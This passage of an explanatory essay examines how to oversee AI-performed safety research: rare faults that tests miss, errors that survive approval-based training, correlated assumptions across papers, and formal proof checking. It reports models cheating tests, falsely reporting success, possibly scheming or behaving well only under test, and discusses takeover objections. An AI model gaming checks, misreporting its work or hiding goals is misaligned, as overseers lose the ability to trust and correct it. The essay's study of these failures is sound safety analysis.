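| Objection | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano: the AI might suspect that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data and will insert harmful "mistakes" | A simpler theory explains the data equally well without the beings |
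| David Krueger: "do this task optimally" may be simpler to learn than "do it as a human would" | No human has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task, so the data contradict the simpler rule |
| Gwern Branwen: the AI might continue a story about a superintelligence that takes over | A human author couldn't write a plan that works in the real world, so neither would an imitator |

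The replies are fairly convincing about a system that only imitates. But developers also train current models with rewards for good results, and Cohen and Hutter say their reasoning does not cover AI that acts to maximize reward. Their conclusion is also limited to extinction. An AI that imitated people perfectly would still commit fraud and make careless mistakes, because people do.

### Faults too rare to find

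A dangerous fault can be too rare to appear in a test and still be common in use. Suppose an AI's work matches the experts' except that one output in 100,000 contains a disastrous fault. The chance that at least one appears among 10,000 test items is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%.

A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses will occur about 100 times in ten million. A test would need about 300,000 items to have a 95% chance of including the fault even once. If a test of 10,000 items finds no fault, the true rate could still be three in 10,000, or 3,000 faults in ten million uses.

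Even if a fault appears, the score may not show it. One more correct label in 10,000 raises the judges' accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, far less than it varies by chance. The organizer would have to read the individual items and recognize the fault.

Experts can also make disastrous mistakes in one of every 100,000 reports. But an expert who writes 50 reports a year would need 2,000 years to write 100,000, and different experts tend to make different mistakes. All copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers it learned in training. If a certain kind of question triggers such a fault in a model, every copy will probably fail on it, and anyone who discovers the question can trigger the fault at will. Adding test items doesn't help if the AI behaves well only because it is being tested.

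### When AI does the safety research

When AI does research on AI safety, oversight depends on whether the work is correct. Developers might use today's models to study whether the next generation is safe, use that generation to study the one after it, and hand over more of the work each time. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at AISI, warns that ordinary mistakes in this process could produce a convincing but badly wrong conclusion that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AIs doing the research are not deliberately sabotaging it.

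The trouble comes from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what an experiment implies. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they study substitutes, such as its honesty in artificial situations. Someone then has to judge how far those results apply to its behavior in the real world.

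Human researchers misjudge such things too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the AI's errors to be harder to find. Developers train AI on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Suppose 20 of every 100 AI-written papers contain a serious error, and reviewers notice half of them. If training eliminates the errors they notice, 10 of every 100 papers will still contain one. The papers have improved, but reviewers now find no errors and may conclude that there are none.

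AI errors may also be unfamiliar. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that tests another model for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and saves the test in a file called "scheming_test.py". The name reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

Unfamiliar errors undermine the safety argument from indistinguishability, because the limit of ε/(s − f) depends on judges recognizing both sources' faults equally well. Suppose 2% of human papers have a serious error and reviewers catch half of those errors, while 10% of AI papers have one and reviewers catch a tenth of them. Reviewers then reject 1% of the papers from each source, so the two sets look equally reliable even though serious errors are five times as common in the AI papers.

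The amount of research also matters. A reviewer who works 40 hours a week can spend four hours on each of ten papers, but only 12 minutes on each of 200. And an AI might eventually base a safety argument on ideas that no human can follow, in which case extra time wouldn't help.

### Ten papers with the same mistake

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a group of papers even if each one is sound on its own terms. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but if they all rely on the same theory of how AI behaves, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

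For example, suppose a model is equally likely to be scheming or safe beforehand. A safe model always gets a favorable result, and a scheming one gets a favorable result from one paper in three. Ten favorable results from independent papers reduce the chance that the model is scheming to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is false, and that every paper would then be favorable whether or not the model was scheming. Ten favorable results now reduce the chance of scheming only to about 9%, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would leave it at 9%.

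Human scientists share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Their mistake did little harm, though it lasted decades, but if developers release a dangerous AI because of a mistaken assumption, they may not get the chance to correct it.

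Copies of one model probably share more assumptions than human researchers do, because they have the same weights and training data. A source test that looks at one paper at a time can't detect this. The AI's ten papers could each be indistinguishable from an expert's and still be much more alike than ten papers by different experts. The organizer would have to compare whole sets of papers, as with the model that memorized one excellent report.

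The argument is mostly theoretical, and nobody has measured how many errors in AI-run safety research escape review. But Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models can mislead. When developers set impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Models would presumably cheat much less on tasks they can complete, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

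In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies collect the missing data, for example by reviewing past work to find out how well their oversight caught errors. They also give reasons why automation could make oversight easier. AI systems leave detailed logs, companies can monitor them constantly in a way that people would not accept, and better systems may make fewer mistakes.

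### Research that experiments can test

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful, mainly about research that people can check with experiments or mathematics. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work. In the first, researchers try to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats. Normal science, such as most biology, requires more judgment, but researchers can make predictions and run new experiments when they disagree. Conceptual research, as Carlsmith calls it, relies mostly on thinking about the question, and people have a much poorer record of reaching agreement on it.

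Much safety research resembles normal science, which people have been fairly good at evaluating. Carlsmith proposes automating this part first. Automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate AI work, which would help people automate the conceptual part. He is also somewhat reassured that companies have strong commercial reasons to work on similar problems, since they need to solve them to automate biology or product design.

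Carlsmith explains why the source of a piece of work still matters when the reader can't tell who produced it. Suppose a detective hears a detailed and consistent alibi from a suspect, Bob. The detective believes it partly because Bob probably couldn't have invented so much consistent detail. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could have, and the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, careful reasoning and tidy results in a research paper are evidence of sound research if the author would have found them hard to fake.

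When evaluators can't judge an AI's work from the output alone, they can study the process that produced it. For example, they could train an AI on easy physics problems and check whether it also does well on medium ones. Success would be some evidence that it will do well on hard problems that nobody can grade. Carlsmith suggests that developers could also train an AI to imitate a leading safety researcher so well that they trust its answers even when they can't evaluate them. It isn't yet clear whether this would work. The method would need the same evidence as the safety argument for imitation, on tasks where judges are least able to provide it.

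These tests have a weakness even if the AI isn't scheming. An AI may learn to produce answers that look right to people instead of answers that are right. People grade easy and medium problems well, so on those the two kinds of answer are nearly the same and the AI would pass. They differ only on the hard problems. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the AI won't learn to recognize it.

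The disagreement is largely about how much judgment remains in research that looks easy to test. An experiment can show that a model gave honest answers to 1,000 questions, but someone still has to decide whether those were the right questions. AI can help by pointing out a flaw, which a person can then check, but an AI's assurance that there are no flaws is much harder to check. Still, Carlsmith's plan allows for difficult judgments, as long as experiments correct enough mistakes for people to get better at them.

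Researchers could measure whether AI errors are harder to catch than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI on research problems that people solved too recently for the solutions to be in its training data. Reviewers who don't know the solutions would assess the AI's work, and the researchers could then count how many wrong conclusions the reviewers accepted. They could do the same with human research and compare the results. That would be far more useful for oversight than knowing whether the reviewers could guess who wrote each paper.

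### Proofs that a computer can check

For some mathematics, it hardly matters whether a professor or an AI wrote the proof. A proof can be written in a formal language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program called a proof checker then verifies each step against those rules, so elegant prose can't make up for a missing step.

*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the checked version in 24 days. An expert might easily recognize the formal proof as AI-made, but that would be no reason to doubt it. The work also exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published human arguments, so expert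 authorship had not guaranteed that every step was correct.

An ordinary written proof offers no such assurance, and Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false proofs as an example of AI error. A false proof can persuade a tired reviewer but should almost never pass a proof checker, so the checker's acceptance is very strong evidence that a proof is correct. That evidence remains strong even if an AI makes a million attempts and submits only the one that passes, whereas the most persuasive of a million essays may just be the most misleading.

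People still have to check that the computer has proved the right theorem. If a definition in the formal version is slightly wrong, the proof may be flawless but still prove something other than what mathematicians wanted. But carefully reading the definitions and the final statement is much easier than reading 15,000 pages of argument.

That remaining step is the hard one in AI safety. A company could ask an AI to prove that a program never deletes a file without permission, because people can define files, deletion and permission precisely. Nobody has a comparable definition of "this model is not scheming". Until someone writes one, a computer can check proofs about parts of an AI system, but people will have to judge whether those parts are enough to make it safe.
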